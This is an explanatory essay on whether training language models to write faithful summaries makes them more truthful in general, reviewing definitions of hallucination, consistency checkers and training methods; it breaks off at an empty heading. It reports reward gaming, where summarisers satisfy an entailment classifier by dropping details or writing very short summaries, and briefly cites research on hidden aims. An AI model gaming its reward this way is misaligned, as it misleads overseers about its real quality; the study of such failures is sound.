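# Does training language models to write faithful summaries make them more truthful in general?

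## Faithfulness, factual accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains statements with no basis, which researchers call hallucinations. Researchers studied the problem early and closely in automatic summarisation, where a model writes a shorter version of a document, because a reader can check each line of the summary against the original. Developers have since automated this check and trained models to do well on it. This training might also make a model more truthful in general, even when it answers questions without a document. Experiments can test whether it does, but interpreting them requires distinguishing between faithfulness, factual accuracy, truthfulness and honesty.

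### One news item, four summaries

Here is a short news item about a town that does not exist:

> Ostley's public library reopened on Monday after two years of repairs. The mayor, Ruth Adeyemi, cut the ribbon and read aloud from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, first published in 1820. The repairs cost £3 million, a third more than the council had planned.

The novel does exist, and the item has its date wrong: *Frankenstein* came out in 1818. Suppose that a model produces these summaries:

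- Ostley's library has reopened after two years of repairs.
- Ostley's library has closed for two years of repairs.
- Ostley's mayor reopened the library with a reading from *Frankenstein*, a novel that first appeared without its author's name.
- Ostley's mayor reopened the library with a reading from *Frankenstein*, a novel of 1820.

All of them are abstractive summaries, meaning that the model writes its own sentences instead of copying them from the document, as an extractive summariser does. The item supports the line about the reopening and contradicts the line about the closure. The remark about the missing author's name is true (Shelley published the first edition anonymously), but nobody could learn it from the item. The line with the date accurately reproduces the item, including its mistake.

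*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual vocabulary for such cases. It counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any wording that the document does not support. Paraphrases count as supported, as does anything a reader can infer from the document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, as "has closed" misrepresents the repairs. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document lacks, such as the anonymous first edition. The summary with the wrong date contains no hallucination, because its source document supports that date.

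Maynez and colleagues then had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four by neural systems of the time and one by the journalist who wrote the article. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73 to 79 per cent of the systems' summaries. For the journalists the figure was 76.9 per cent, which puts the BBC's staff squarely in the middle of the four machines. The reason is harmless. The journalist's sentence introduces the article, and it often carries facts that the body does not repeat. When annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and web searches, over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations turned out to be false. (The researchers presumed the journalists' sentences to be true and left them out of this check.)

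Those systems are long obsolete, so their rates are not a guide to current models. But the comparison still shows that mostly false text and presumably true text can receive nearly the same faithfulness score. The study's automatic measure, a test of entailment (whether one text, if true, makes another true), showed a similar gap. Its correlation with the annotators' verdicts was 0.43 for faithfulness but only 0.26 for truth.

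### What each property compares

The properties differ in what they set a statement against.

- Faithfulness compares a text with its source. A text is faithful when the source supports every statement in it.
- Factual accuracy compares a statement with the world, whatever any source contains.
- Truthfulness is a tendency of a model: the tendency to avoid asserting false things. The comparison is again with the world, but a model can also satisfy it by declining to answer when it does not know.
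- Honesty compares a model's assertions with what the model itself holds to be true. An honest model asserts only that, even when it has a reason to say otherwise.

Faithfulness is also called "factual consistency", a name that can mislead because a text can be consistent with a source that has its facts wrong. Specialists also use the terms loosely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study that trained summarisers on human preferences, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked raters to score summaries of Reddit posts for "accuracy". The instructions described faithfulness, since they defined accuracy as the degree to which the post states what the summary states.

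For the difference between truthfulness and honesty, the standard reference is Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a paper on how to develop and govern AI systems that do not lie. It sets out three conditions, which must hold for any statement p:

- Truthful: if the system asserts p, then p is true.
- Honest: if the system asserts p, then the system believes p.
- Undeluded: if the system believes p, then p is true.

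An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, because it asserts only what it believes and believes only what is true. Neither condition is enough alone, since an honest system with false beliefs sincerely states falsehoods, and a system with perfect beliefs can still lie. A truthful system is not necessarily honest either, because it can assert something it believes is false and be right by accident. Evans and colleagues also warn of "strategic delusion". If the rules require only honesty, people can gain from a system with convenient false beliefs, which it can then state sincerely.

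Real models violate each of these conditions some of the time, so in practice truthfulness and honesty are matters of degree. Honesty is harder to measure because researchers have to establish what the model believes. They still have to do so under the definition that the AI company Anthropic uses on its Alignment Science blog, where a lie is a statement the model believes to be false, even without the intent to deceive that the everyday word usually implies.

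In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measure whether knowledge is accessible to a model, which can partly substitute for measuring belief. They count knowledge as accessible if some rewording of the question, with no added hints, produces the correct answer, and they find that about ten rewordings are enough for a fairly stable result. Accessibility is weaker than belief, because a model that answers 1818 to one wording and 1820 to another can evidently produce the right date, but we can't tell which date it believes.

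The table below applies the four properties to answers about *Frankenstein*, treating each answer as the model's own claim about the world. One answer cannot establish a tendency, so the last two columns record only whether the answer fits the tendency.

| What the model writes | What the model holds true | Faithful to the item? | Accurate? | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a summary: "first appeared without its author's name" | The same | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
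| In a summary: "a novel of 1820" | The date is 1818 | Yes | No | No | No |
| In a summary: "a novel of 1820" | The date is 1820, on the strength of the item | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| With no item: "1820" | The date is 1820 | No source | No | No | Yes |
| With no item: "1818", to agree with the user | The date is 1820 | No source | Yes | Yes | No |
| With no item: "I don't know" | Nothing about the date | No source | No date to check | Yes | Yes |

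Accuracy and truthfulness differ only when a model is judged over many answers or when it refuses to answer. A model that gets one date right and most other dates wrong has given an accurate answer but is not truthful.

### Where the definitions strain

The table's assumption that a summary is the model's own claim is questionable, because people often read a summary as a report, implicitly prefaced by "according to the document". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formalized this reading as a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

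Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that states George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 at the release passes their test, although the passage doesn't give his age. They deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

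Read as "According to the item, *Frankenstein* is a novel of 1820", the summary also passes. It then makes a claim only about the item, and that claim is true, so a model that remembers 1818 could write it honestly. The same words are therefore true or false depending on whether the convention is to treat a summary as a report of the item or as a claim about the novel, and readers can't tell which from the words alone.

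How a summary is interpreted matters a good deal for whether faithfulness training makes models more truthful in general. If a summary is a report of what a document says, the training rewards true statements about the document, and faithfulness seems to be a narrow form of truthfulness. If a summary is an assertion about the world, the training rewards false statements whenever the document contains an error.

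Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. They think it may draw on background knowledge, provided that the result is factual. They point out that a good report on a match reflects an understanding of the game.

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine tasks, is stricter. It counts all statements in a summary that the text does not entail as hallucinations, "even if they are factually correct". Training on this rule penalises the remark about the anonymous first edition. When over 90 per cent of additions were false, a penalty on all additions fell mostly on falsehoods. But in the 2020 study, the system with the best pretraining also had the largest share of summaries that were unfaithful but true, at 7.8 per cent of its output. The strict rule will probably penalise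 more true statements as models learn more facts.

A model that says nothing makes no unsupported statements, and it trivially meets the conditions for truthfulness and honesty in *Truthful AI*, whatever it believes. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Evans accepts that a truthful system need not be knowledgeable and may give vague answers or refuse to reveal information, though it will be most useful if it is also knowledgeable and candid.

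This makes a drop in the number of false statements ambiguous. The model may be giving more right answers, or it may be answering less often. Ravichander and colleagues report both how often a model responds and how often its responses contain hallucinations. A claim of improved truthfulness is hard to assess without both numbers.

A model can also make sincere mistakes. If its training data contained many pages with the wrong date 1820, it will give that date when asked, and by Anthropic's definition it is not lying. It is still untruthful by the strict condition in *Truthful AI*, because the statement is false. Yet Evans suggests that we might call a system truthful even if it repeats an expert consensus that happens to be wrong, since the best human experts sometimes make false statements too. This allowance is sensible, but it makes truthfulness depend partly on the quality of the model's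 evidence, and not only on the facts.

### One word for several failures

Much of the literature groups all of this under "hallucination". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a typical example, divides hallucination into "factuality hallucination", where the text conflicts with knowledge of the world, and "faithfulness hallucination", where the text departs from the prompt or from retrieved material. This preserves the distinction, but the shared term suggests that the two are varieties of one problem.

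Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this arrangement in *HalluLens*. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data, and treat factuality, or agreement with the world, as a separate matter. In one example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, when Paris has since held them. The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another, a model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true of the world but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

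The proposal changes the meaning of "extrinsic". In 2020 the word described material that goes beyond the source document, but in *HalluLens* it describes material that is inconsistent with the training data. If a summary adds that the first edition of *Frankenstein* was anonymous, and this isn't in the source document, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination in the older sense. It isn't one in the newer sense, because any large training set will mention the fact. It may instead count as intrinsic, because *HalluLens* extends that label to content that the input does not support. Two papers can therefore correctly report opposite results on "extrinsic hallucination" if they define it differently.

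Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, instead try to cover all hallucinations with one definition. They ask an evaluator to specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which determines how to resolve disagreements between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

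For a summary, the reference world is the document, which the model sees in full and which overrides everything else. For a closed-book question, the reference world is the real one, and the model must answer from memory, with no document or search. The date 1820 is therefore correct in the Ostley summary but a hallucination as an answer to a closed-book quiz question.

In their opening example, a prompt includes the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher who works on open questions might not.

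Making the settings explicit is an improvement, but the unification is less complete than claimed. An addition that the document neither supports nor contradicts seems to be classed as unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. The remark about the anonymous edition, a clear extrinsic hallucination by the 2020 definition, would then no longer count as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues use the word differently again, applying it only to confident errors and treating expressed uncertainty separately. They divide confident errors into those that some rewording of the question corrects and those that no rewording corrects. In the second case, the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot access it, and is likely to need new information or further training.

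An audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences, found that only 35 per cent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported their own work had done so.

Training that brings a model's text into closer agreement with documents in its prompt might also make its answers agree more closely with the world when the prompt contains no document, but the second doesn't seem to follow from the first. It can appear to follow when both problems are called "hallucination", because we would expect training that reduces a single fault in summaries to reduce it everywhere. Liu and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask whether a method that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" in one setting can be expected to do so in another.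 They add that a model might improve on faithful summaries and get worse on factual accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the failures are different. Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models and found that a model's hallucination rate in any one domain did not strongly predict its rate in the others. GPT-4's rate ranged from 4 to 86 per cent depending on the task.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty detect hallucinations, both in tasks with a supplied text and in questions answered from memory. The association between estimated uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially from one setting to another. If both kinds of error had a single cause, one would expect a method that detects one kind to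 do better at detecting the other.

Neither study shows how training affects these errors, because both compare existing models, most of them small or old by now. The same training could still reduce errors that look different. But the results are a reason not to assume that training that reduces one kind of error will reduce the others.

### What training changes, and the question of transfer

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next word or fragment of a word. Most of its parametric knowledge, the information it can produce without looking anything up, comes from this stage. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as articles paired with good summaries, which it learns to imitate one word or fragment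 at a time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, illustrates what the later stages of training do. A pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplies George W. Bush, then continues with Florida politics and scraps of web pages. A model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. In this example, the further training changed how the model presents a fact it could already produce.

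In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, which receives a score called a reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from an automatic consistency checker or from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Lambert stresses that this method works on whole responses, that it also teaches a model what to avoid, and that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can learn to earn high rewards without doing what the developer wants.

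Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as close to ordinary supervised learning.

Suppose a developer uses DPO to train a model for faithfulness. The developer gives the model the Ostley item with two summaries and marks "has reopened" as better than "has closed". The model learns to favour answers like the preferred summary, which agrees with both the item and the facts in Ostley. Nothing in the pair identifies which kind of agreement earned the preference, so the model could acquire a general tendency to say only what is true, or a habit of staying close to whatever text the prompt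 contains. That habit is useful, but it can't guide the model's answers when the prompt contains no source text.

Transfer occurs when training on one task changes a model's behaviour on tasks that the training left out. Stiennon and colleagues saw a modest case of this when their models, trained on Reddit posts, also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news. Both tasks gave the model a document to summarise. For faithfulness training to make models more truthful in general, its effects would have to transfer much further, first to questions that come without a source and then to situations in which a model has some reason to say something it does not believe.

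Stiennon and colleagues also explained why a laboratory concerned with AI safety should care about summaries. A summariser that makes up facts does little harm, and its mistakes are easy to spot, but more powerful systems doing more important work will probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. If people can train good behaviour only where they can check it, they need to know whether it spreads to situations where they can't. Faithful summarisation lets researchers study this problem on a small scale. They can train a model to summarise documents faithfully, then measure how truthfully it answers questions without a document, such as when *Frankenstein* was published.

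## How models are trained to keep summaries faithful

Training a model for faithfulness requires an automatic test of whether a document supports a summary, because people can't judge every summary the model writes during training. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is unsuitable because it counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, so a single wrong word barely changes the score. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two sentences about a holiday in Hawaii that have opposite meanings but differ only by the word "not".

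Researchers therefore built consistency checkers, which compare a summary with its source. Most of these either test whether the source entails the summary or ask questions about the content and compare the answers found in the two texts.

### Checking by entailment

An entailment checker uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text (the premise), if true, makes another text (the hypothesis) true. The checker uses the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

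If the premise is the Ostley news item and the hypothesis is "Ostley's library has reopened after two years of repairs", the probability should be close to 1. It should be close to 0 for the summary that says the library "has closed". It should also be low for the remark that *Frankenstein* first appeared without its author's name, which the item neither supports nor contradicts, and high for "a novel of 1820". A developer can use the probability directly as a score, or pick a threshold such as 0.5 and treat everything above it as supported.

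Early NLI models did this badly. Huang and colleagues explain that these models were trained on premises of a sentence or two, while a news article runs to hundreds of words, and that they relied on shortcuts such as word overlap. The summary about the closure shares most of its words with the item, so a model relying on word overlap would tend to miss the error. Researchers responded by training on longer premises, or by splitting the document into pieces and combining the results.

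Larger models also helped. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) tested 12 automatic measures on 11 collections of human judgments, covering tasks including summarization, dialogue and fact-checking. Large NLI models and question-answering checkers did best, and combining the two worked better still.

### Checking by questions

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a checker called QAGS. Applied to the summary "Ostley's mayor reopened the library with a reading from *Frankenstein*, a novel of 1820", it would work like this:

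1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "Ostley's mayor", "*Frankenstein*" and "1820".
2. A question-writing model produces questions that have these phrases as answers, for instance "When did *Frankenstein* come out?" QAGS writes up to 100 candidates for each summary and keeps 20.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It can also report that a text contains no answer.
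4. QAGS measures how many words the two answers share and averages the result over all questions.

Both texts give 1820 as the answer to the question about the date, so it gets full marks. The news item has no answer to a question about what was missing from the first edition, so that question scores zero. The false report of a closure is harder to catch because the names and nouns in that summary (the library, two years of repairs) all match the item, and only the verb is wrong. An entailment model is probably better at finding this mistake because it reads the whole sentence.

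Counting shared words also misses matches such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", which have no words in common. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) first uses an NLI model to judge whether the answer from the source entails the answer from the text under test. Entailment scores 1, while a contradiction or a question that the source cannot answer scores 0. If the model finds neither entailment nor contradiction, Q² uses the shared-word count. Honovich and colleagues designed Q² for chatbots that reply based on a Wikipedia passage, but it works on summaries too.

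None of these checkers matches human judgments closely. The correlation between QAGS scores and human judgments was 0.55 on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights that stay close to the text. It was only 0.17 on XSum, the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had used, where the journalist's opening sentence serves as the summary. ROUGE's correlation on XSum was even lower, and the human annotators also agreed with one another less on that dataset.

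Wang and colleagues also note that a "summary" that copies out the whole article gets a perfect score. In practice, one that says almost nothing does too. This limitation matters more when developers train a model against a checker, because they then need something else to stop the model from doing either.

### Filtering, control phrases and contrastive pairs

The simplest use of a checker is to clean the training data. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an entailment classifier over the XSum training set and discarded every article whose reference summary failed, which left 60 per cent of the set. A model trained on the remainder wrote summaries that passed the same classifier 74.5 per cent of the time, against 63.9 per cent for a model trained on the full set.

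Strictly filtering the training data leaves a model with little to learn from. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, used WikiBio, which pairs tables of biographical facts with opening sentences from Wikipedia. Of those sentences, 62 per cent contain information that the table lacks. A model trained on the cleanest fifth of the data made more precise statements but left out more of what the table contained.

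*FACTPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) repairs the reference summaries instead of discarding them. In one example, an article mentions a footballer only as "Arteta", while the reference summary calls him "Mikel Arteta". The corrector deletes "Mikel" because the article does not contain it. The first name is correct, so this deletion trains the model to leave out true information.

Filippova's own solution was to keep all the data and label it. Her method estimates how much of each training sentence the table fails to support and puts one of five tags in front of the input accordingly. The model learns to associate each tag with a degree of hallucination, here meaning unsupported text. When the model is used, every input gets the tag for the lowest degree. Human raters judged 66 to 76 per cent of the resulting sentences faithful, depending on how she had estimated support, against 51 per cent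 without tags. With the estimation method that gave better coverage, the sentences conveyed as many facts from the table as they did without tags.

Roit and colleagues tried the same idea on XSum, using a phrase that marked whether the classifier had passed the reference summary. The classifier passed 71.6 per cent of the new summaries. Training with a control phrase teaches a model when to add unsupported material rather than to stop adding it, and Filippova's model adds more when given the opposite tag.

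Contrastive training shows the model bad summaries alongside good ones. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, started from reference summaries such as one about a short-eared owl, found emaciated in Flintshire and now recovering. They produced faulty versions in several ways:

- They swapped a name for another from the same article, so that the owl turned up in Bettisfield.
- They blanked out a name and let a model fill the gap without access to the article, which put the owl in a field in South Yorkshire.
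- They gave a summariser the article and the start of the reference, and let it write a new ending, which moved the owl to Nottinghamshire.
- They collected summaries in which a summariser had assigned a low probability to a name or number that it wrote.

Training then makes the model's internal representations of good summaries more similar to one another and less similar to those of faulty summaries, while still training the model to write the reference summaries.

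Cao and Wang examined 600 summaries by hand and found that, among additions the article did not support, the models tended to assign higher probabilities to those that could be confirmed on Wikipedia than to those that could not. In a sentence about a testimonial match for Wayne Rooney, a model gave his first name, which was correct but absent from the article, a probability of 0.92. It gave only 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", an opponent for which the annotators found no support. Training against summaries with low-probability names therefore probably penalises false additions more than true ones.

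The weak point of contrastive training is that it uses reference summaries as its good examples. Human raters later found that only 23.6 per cent of XSum's reference summaries were fully supported by their articles, so on that collection the training often teaches a model to prefer an unsupported sentence written by a journalist to one written by a machine.

### Reinforcement learning with an entailment reward

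Filtering and control phrases use the checker once, on text that people wrote. Roit and colleagues used it continuously, on the model's own output. They first trained their largest summariser, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, to imitate XSum's reference summaries. Their checker was an entailment classifier of the same size from *TRUE*.

Training then ran in a loop. The model wrote a summary, the classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed it, and an update made high-scoring summaries more likely. The loop needs articles but no reference summaries. For a complete summary, the reward is

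reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log [P_start(summary) / P_new(summary)]

P(entailed) is the classifier's probability. P_start and P_new are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to the summary. When the model in training assigns a summary a much higher probability than the starting model did, the second term is negative and penalizes the drift. This penalty is meant to prevent the degenerate solutions, because the starting model rarely copied whole articles or wrote three-word summaries.

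The number α sets the balance between gain and penalty. Suppose a change of wording raises the classifier's probability from 5 to 95 per cent. With α at 0.1, the gain outweighs the penalty until the new model is about 19⁹ times as likely as the starting model to write the summary. Over a summary of 25 tokens (words or fragments of words), this allows each token to become, on average, a little under three times as likely. With α at 0.2, the limit is about 1.6 times per token.

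Roit and colleagues trained one version at each setting. They also had three raters judge each of 100 summaries per system on questions including whether the article supported everything in the summary. The table gives their results for the largest model. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with the reference.

| Training | Passed by the classifier | Q² score | Supported, according to raters | ROUGE-L | Length in words |
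|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 41.1 | 27.3% | 37.6 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 31.3% | 36.2 | 20.7 |
| Imitation, control phrase | 71.6% | 43.3 | Not rated | 37.6 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 39.0% | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 56.6% | 34.8 | 17.7 |

The version with the weaker penalty did best on every measure of faithfulness. Its lower ROUGE-L score matters little because the articles support the reference summaries so poorly.

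### The gap between the classifier and the raters

The classifier passed nearly 95 per cent of the final summaries, but the raters accepted under 57 per cent. Some of this difference comes from the raters' strictness, as they were told to answer "no" at any slight deviation. All three raters agreed on only 60 per cent of the summaries. The gap was also nearly the same before reinforcement learning (37 points) as after it (38 points).

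The classifier's figure and the raters' figure both rose by about 30 points. Q², which was not used in training, also rose. These results show that the summaries became more faithful, because the raters' figure would have stayed the same if the model had only learned to exploit the classifier.

Training changed the kind of error that remained. At the start, the raters faulted about 73 per cent of summaries and the classifier rejected 36 per cent, so the classifier caught at most half of the failures. By the end, the raters still faulted 43 per cent and the classifier rejected 5 per cent, so it caught at most one failure in eight. This comparison is rough because the raters saw only a sample of the test set. The model stopped making most of the errors that the classifier could detect but kept making most of the others, so more training against the same classifier would have corrected very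 little. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fix errors the classifier misses.

Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most of the raters had faulted. In 28 of them, the problem was confined to an added detail, usually a name, number, place or role. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. They accept that the title was correct but count it as an error because the article did not give it. The classifier had passed most of these summaries. The researchers suggest that it may draw on knowledge from its training as well as on the article. If so, the reward unintentionally penalized additions less when they matched that knowledge.

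They also examined 60 cases where a summary changed during training and the classifier's verdict flipped, usually from rejection to approval. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of these and replaced something specific with something vaguer in 13. For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In another case, a summary of a report about two arrests after a boy's death lost the words "on suspicion of manslaughter" and changed the boy's age from three to four, and the classifier approved the revised version.

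Much of the improvement therefore came from putting less in the summaries. This is a reasonable way to be faithful, and raters judged that 78 per cent of the final summaries contained the important information, up from 62 per cent. But the smallest model, T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, cut too much. Even with the stronger penalty, it learned to score well on the classifier by writing summaries half as long as the references. The classifier's score alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that has learned to make more accurate claims.

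### From Reddit posts to news

Roit and colleagues also tested transfer, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with a model trained on human preferences. They trained T5-XXL on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, and then had it summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles without any training on news. The classifier passed 95.0 per cent of these summaries, compared with 92.5 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning and 91.5 per cent for Stiennon and colleagues' model on the same articles.

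Because the starting figures were so high, the failure rates are easier to compare. On Reddit posts, where the training took place, the rate of rejected summaries fell by about nine tenths, from 5.9 to 0.6 per cent. Some of the improvement carried over to news, where the rate fell by a third, from 7.5 to 5.0 per cent. The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than for XSum, since no raters checked the news summaries. They were scored by the same classifier that had supplied the reward, and Q² rose by only 1.6 points.

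### Methods for large language models

More recent work applies similar ideas to general-purpose language models, which can summarise on request without special training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, argue that earlier methods were too coarse, because an unfaithful summary by a language model usually goes wrong in only a few words. They had four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, summarise news articles and chat conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked every stretch of a summary that was inconsistent with the source, which produced about 112,000 training examples.

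In one conversation, Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to send the shop's address. A model trained only on good examples wrote in its summary that Robert agreed to help "by providing the address of the store". Most of that summary is fine, and the aim of training is to discourage only the faulty words.

They compared three ways to train a model away from unfaithful summaries. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the marked words, so each update makes them less likely. Unlikelihood training maximises log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a marked word. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a fraction of the second's.

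All the methods improved the scores, but gradient ascent helped only slightly and left the model unable to write coherent text when the faulty examples were weighted heavily. This is probably because gradient ascent keeps pushing a word's score down at nearly full strength even after the word has become very improbable, while the push from unlikelihood training fades as the word's probability approaches zero.

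The gains were modest. For the largest model on the chat conversations, a consistency score out of 5 rose from 4.58 to 4.75 with unlikelihood training and to 4.76 with task vector negation. GPT-4o assigned that score and had also marked the errors used for training, so the models may again have learned to satisfy one particular checker. Scores from a separate checker, AlignScore, also improved. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate GPT-4o's markings, and they used no human raters.

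Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, try to avoid relying on a single checker. The model writes two nearly identical summaries of a document, and two checkers that need little compute score both, one by similarity to the source and the other by entailment. The method discards pairs where the checkers rank the summaries differently (27 to 37 per cent of pairs) and uses the rest as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Because the summaries in a pair differ by only a few words, the preference is more likely to concern a fact than style.

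Ye and colleagues evaluated the results with checkers they had not used in training, which makes their figures more convincing than scores from the training checker. On XSum, the AlignScore of BART, a summariser from 2020, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. The newer models started higher and gained less. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 82.5 to 83.2. Ye and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model gained least because the checkers scored only its final summary and ignored mistakes in the reasoning before it.

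They also found that training on human preferences can make summaries less faithful. It lowered AlignScore for all three models they tested. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, it mostly rated the summaries written before faithfulness training as better, and those written afterwards won 39 to 51 per cent of comparisons. The later summaries contained less detail, much as in 2023.

### What the reward leaves out

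The reward formula depends only on the article, the summary and the two models, so no term compares the summary with the world. This follows from the definition in *TRUE*, which requires a text to agree with its source "regardless" of whether the text is correct. Honovich and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that judgments about the real world depend on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs, citing Heidegger.

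For the Ostley item, a summary that calls *Frankenstein* "a novel of 1820" should get a full score, and one that corrects the date to 1818 should score close to zero. Any help from facts the classifier has memorized would be accidental. Roit and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that automatic summaries can amplify misinformation when the input is untrustworthy.

Researchers could not sensibly test whether the early systems had become more truthful in other settings. A T5 model trained only on XSum summaries turns articles into sentences. It has no established way of answering a question about *Frankenstein*, so researchers could not compare its answers before and after faithfulness training. The LLaMA models in the newer studies can answer such questions, but Huang et al. and Ye et al. measured only their summaries.

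## The argument for transfer, and what else the training might teach

The claim that faithfulness training makes a model more truthful in general rests on four premises, each of which builds on the one before:

1. The training lowers the real rate of unsupported statements in summaries, not only the checker's score.
2. What the model learns carries over to other tasks that supply a source.
3. It also carries over to questions that come without a source.
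4. The gain on those questions reflects a disposition to assert only what the model believes.

The first three premises are enough for a conclusion about truthfulness. The fourth extends that conclusion to honesty, which matters because a model may make fewer false statements in an ordinary quiz and still agree with a user who wrongly insists that *Frankenstein* came out in 1820.

### Why each step might hold

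The first premise has direct support. After Roit and colleagues trained a summariser with feedback from an entailment classifier, human raters judged about twice as large a share of its summaries to be fully supported.

The second is plausible because the rule behind the reward, to state only what the text supports, isn't specific to news or summaries. A model that learned it could apply it to a contract or to a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) relied on this kind of transfer in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*. They trained models to pick names from a list without inventing any, hoping the models would also invent less when working from real documents.

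Their preferred method optimised an addition to the model's system message, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, and left its weights unchanged. They expected such "high-level instructions" to carry over well to other tasks. They also worried that a model would learn accidental features of the training task. For example, if it happened to write line breaks only when it invented names, the training might teach it never to write a line break. In several of their tests, training all the weights made the models invent more on real documents, and most faithfulness training also changes the weights.

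The third premise requires the model to learn a broader rule, something like "do not state what you lack support for". In a summary the support is the document, while in a closed-book question it can only be what the model remembers. The same internal mechanism would have to govern both cases.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) partly supports the argument for transfer. It concludes that models have a general "truth direction", a pattern in their internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, as well as separate directions for particular domains. But the domain-specific directions worked better than the general one for changing what a model does. Faithfulness training could therefore act on a pattern specific to documents without making the general one more influential.

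On the fourth premise, *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that training a model to admit simple factual errors also made it more likely to admit hidden aims. *Split Personality Training* (2026) is less encouraging. An honest persona trained to report a model's misbehaviour worked well on topics outside the training data, except for made-up statistics. The suggested explanation is that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false. An unsupported detail in a summary resembles an invented figure more than a lie, so training against such details may have little effect on lying.

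### Emergent misalignment

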